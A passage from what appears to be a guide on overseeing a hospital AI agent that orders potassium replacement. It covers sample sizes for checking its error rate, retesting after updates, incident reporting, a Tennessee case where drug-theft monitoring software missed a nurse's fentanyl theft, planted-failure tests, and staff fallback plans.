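| 100 | 3% | 5 |
| 250 | 1.2% | 12.5 |
| 300 | 1% | 15 |
| 3,000 | 0.1% | 150 |

Finding no errors in 250 checks, the size of the first review stage in Utah's pilots, is not enough to show that the error rate is below 1%. Even 300 checks are not enough if one of them finds a wrong order, because the true rate could then be as high as about 1.6%.

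Even the 1% is less comforting than it sounds. At 20 orders a day it allows up to 73 wrong orders a year on one ward. It also rests on assumptions that a hospital can easily break:

- **The checker catches every error.** If she catches 60%, a clean run of 300 shows only that the rate is below about 1.7%.
- **All orders carry the same risk.** Half of the 300 are blood tests, so she has checked only 150 doses, and the limit for doses is 2%. If 15 of the 300 orders were for patients close to the kidney limit, the error rate among such patients could still be about 18%.
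- **The sample includes the failures.** A patient who got no order cannot appear in a sample of orders. She should start from the laboratory's low potassium results and ask what happened to each patient.

At three minutes an order, 300 checks take 15 hours, or an hour a day for 15 days. The hospital has to take that hour from the pharmacist's other work and should include it in the cost of the agent.

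### After a software update

The 300 checks apply only to the version she checked. Joyce and colleagues advise hospitals to require vendors to point out any version change that could affect patient safety. Changes elsewhere also matter, such as a new laboratory machine, a revised protocol or a ward moving its shift change to 19:30.

After any of these, the hospital should rerun a fixed set of invented patients whose right answers it has already agreed on. The set should include patients with a missing kidney test, a kidney test from another hospital, a kidney result just above or just below the limit, potassium in the drip, and a second low result an hour after the first. Somebody also has to confirm that messages reach the right person on both shifts, that the stop button works, and that the log still records what the agent read. These checks might take an afternoon.

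An update restarts the count of 300, at least for the parts of the agent it changed. If the vendor updates the software once a month, the ward will spend half its time under full checking, and if updates come every two weeks, it will never reach 300. A hospital can reasonably ask for fewer updates or refuse optional ones.

### Why incident reports miss the software

Joyce and colleagues give several reasons why hospitals' existing systems for reporting mistakes may miss AI errors. These systems depend on clinicians, patients and families noticing harm, but patients mostly cannot see the AI tools that affect their care. Staff don't always know that a tool was involved either, so they may report the event as something else or not at all. Frequent updates can change a tool's risks, and a tool may repeat the same error without anyone recognizing it as an error.

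In the potassium case, a nurse would probably file a report about a missed dose. The form has a box for "medication omitted" but nothing that would point anyone to the agent. Ten such reports from ten wards would look like separate cases of a nurse forgetting a dose.

Duke Health, where one of the paper's three authors works, added an AI flag to its ordinary report form. When a report is flagged, an AI specialist and a clinical reviewer join the usual investigation, together with the tool's clinical and technical owners. The flag is easy to add and saves staff from learning a second system, but a nurse who doesn't know an AI agent was involved won't tick it. If the agent has its own account, the record system could set the flag automatically whenever the agent has handled the patient's orders that day. Joyce and colleagues based their advice on a workshop and conversations with hospitals,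 companies and regulators, and they give no figures for how many events hospitals miss or how many more the flag finds.

Near misses are worth reporting too, since they are more common than injuries. *Handling change during operation*, guidance from the Centre for Assuring Autonomy at the University of York, recommends that hospitals identify and review incidents and near misses that result from handovers between AI and staff. On the example ward, these would include an order that reached the charge nurse because nobody accepted it, even if the patient got the dose on time.

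### A monitor that raised no alarm in Tennessee

In March 2025, a nurse anesthetist at Erlanger Baroness, the largest hospital in Chattanooga, began taking fentanyl left over from operations. The hospital used Sentri7, AI software that looks for missing drugs. According to CBS News' *At a Tennessee hospital, a nurse stole fentanyl and AI missed it*, which draws on a state nursing board order, colleagues caught him at the end of June because he was slurring his words and swaying with his eyes closed. By then he was using the drug daily. When the hospital reviewed his records, it found about five instances of missing drugs that Sentri7 had not flagged, along with other discrepancies it should have flagged.

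Nobody outside the hospital and the company knows why. The nursing board's order mentions that the software was in an "initial learning phase". An executive at Wolters Kluwer, which sells Sentri7, said in general terms that the software has no such phase, because the company trains it on nine to twelve months of a new hospital's past data. Terri Vidals, a consultant on drug theft, wondered whether the staff had used the software wrongly. Jacob Smith, who oversees drug security at Johns Hopkins Medicine, said such software works less well in operating rooms, where staff dispense and record drugs differently. The company said it was still confident in its product, and the hospital declined to comment.

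In an earlier study, researchers ran the software over two years of data from ten hospitals, and it found all 22 nurses already known to have stolen drugs, some of them more than a year before people had. The lead author worked for the company that then owned the software. Even if the results are accurate, finding known thieves in old data doesn't show that a newly installed copy will work in a particular hospital's operating rooms.

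The failure became known almost by accident. Hospitals have to report stolen drugs to the federal government, but they don't have to mention any software involved or report its malfunctions to anyone. The state released the nursing board's order in a routine batch in December 2025, and the public learned of the failure only when HealthDay (2026) and other outlets reported it in June 2026.

This case shows the problem with a monitor that is silent both when all is well and when it has stopped working, though a single case cannot show how often such software fails. The charge nurse's list of missed potassium results has the same weakness, because an empty list could mean that no results were missed or that the list is broken. The remedy is to test the monitor regularly with a planted failure. On the example ward, the record system could add one invented low result to the list on every shift.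 If it doesn't appear, the charge nurse knows by the end of her shift that the list is broken.

### Taking the task back

Someone will eventually stop the agent, and staff will then have to manage patients' potassium without it. *Agentic Safety and Guardrails* recommends deciding four things in advance: what makes the agent pause automatically, who may pause and restart it, how staff will work in the meantime, and how often the hospital tests the off switch. The assignment table covers who may stop the agent. Planning how staff will work without it is harder, because they may be out of practice.

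The Groningen study shows how fast this can happen. In the first week, nurses followed GRIP-II's exact pump rates 18% of the time. After five weeks, the program ran potassium dosing without interference more than 95% of the time. Physicians' involvement fell from 1.3 to 0.04 times per patient per day. With the same change on a 30-bed ward, physicians would go from making 39 decisions a day to about one. Switching the software off would return the other 38 the same day to physicians whose schedules no longer allow for them. An ordinary ward would have fewer such decisions than intensive care, but even a third as many would noticeably add to the workload of the night physician with three wards.

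For the example ward, the plan could run like this:

1. **Say so.** The charge nurse tells every nurse in person that the agent is off, and a banner on the record system repeats it. Otherwise the day nurse will go on assuming that no message means no problem.
2. **Collect the unfinished work.** The record system prints every order that the agent has issued and nobody has completed. A pharmacist rechecks each dose before a nurse gives it.
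3. **Look back.** If the agent failed at 14:00 and someone noticed at 18:00, the charge nurse goes through every potassium result from those four hours, starting with the lowest.
4. **Work by hand.** Each nurse checks her own patients' results every two hours and starts the standing order herself where the protocol allows it. She pages the physician about everyone else.
5. **Add people.** If the agent stays off for more than one shift, the nurse manager brings in a second physician for the evening or asks the laboratory to phone the ward with low results.

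Staff will be slower than the agent, and the plan should allow for this. In the Boston intensive care records, an average of 3 hours 36 minutes passed between drawing blood for a potassium test and ordering replacement potassium. That time includes the laboratory's work, but a ward working by hand still should not expect to meet time limits set for software. It should treat the patients with the lowest potassium results first.

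The Centre for Assuring Autonomy recommends rehearsing hazards, first in simulation and then as dry runs where the care takes place. The ward could switch the agent off for one planned shift a month, sometimes at night and sometimes at a weekend. Some patients will wait longer for potassium on those shifts. But nurses who joined after the agent arrived may never have run the protocol themselves, and it is better for them to learn on a planned shift with an extra physician on the ward than during a software failure.

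Before restarting the agent, the lead pharmacist reruns the tests on invented patients. She and the charge nurse also check that every dose that staff gave by hand is in the record, because the agent could otherwise order a second dose for a patient who has just taken the first.
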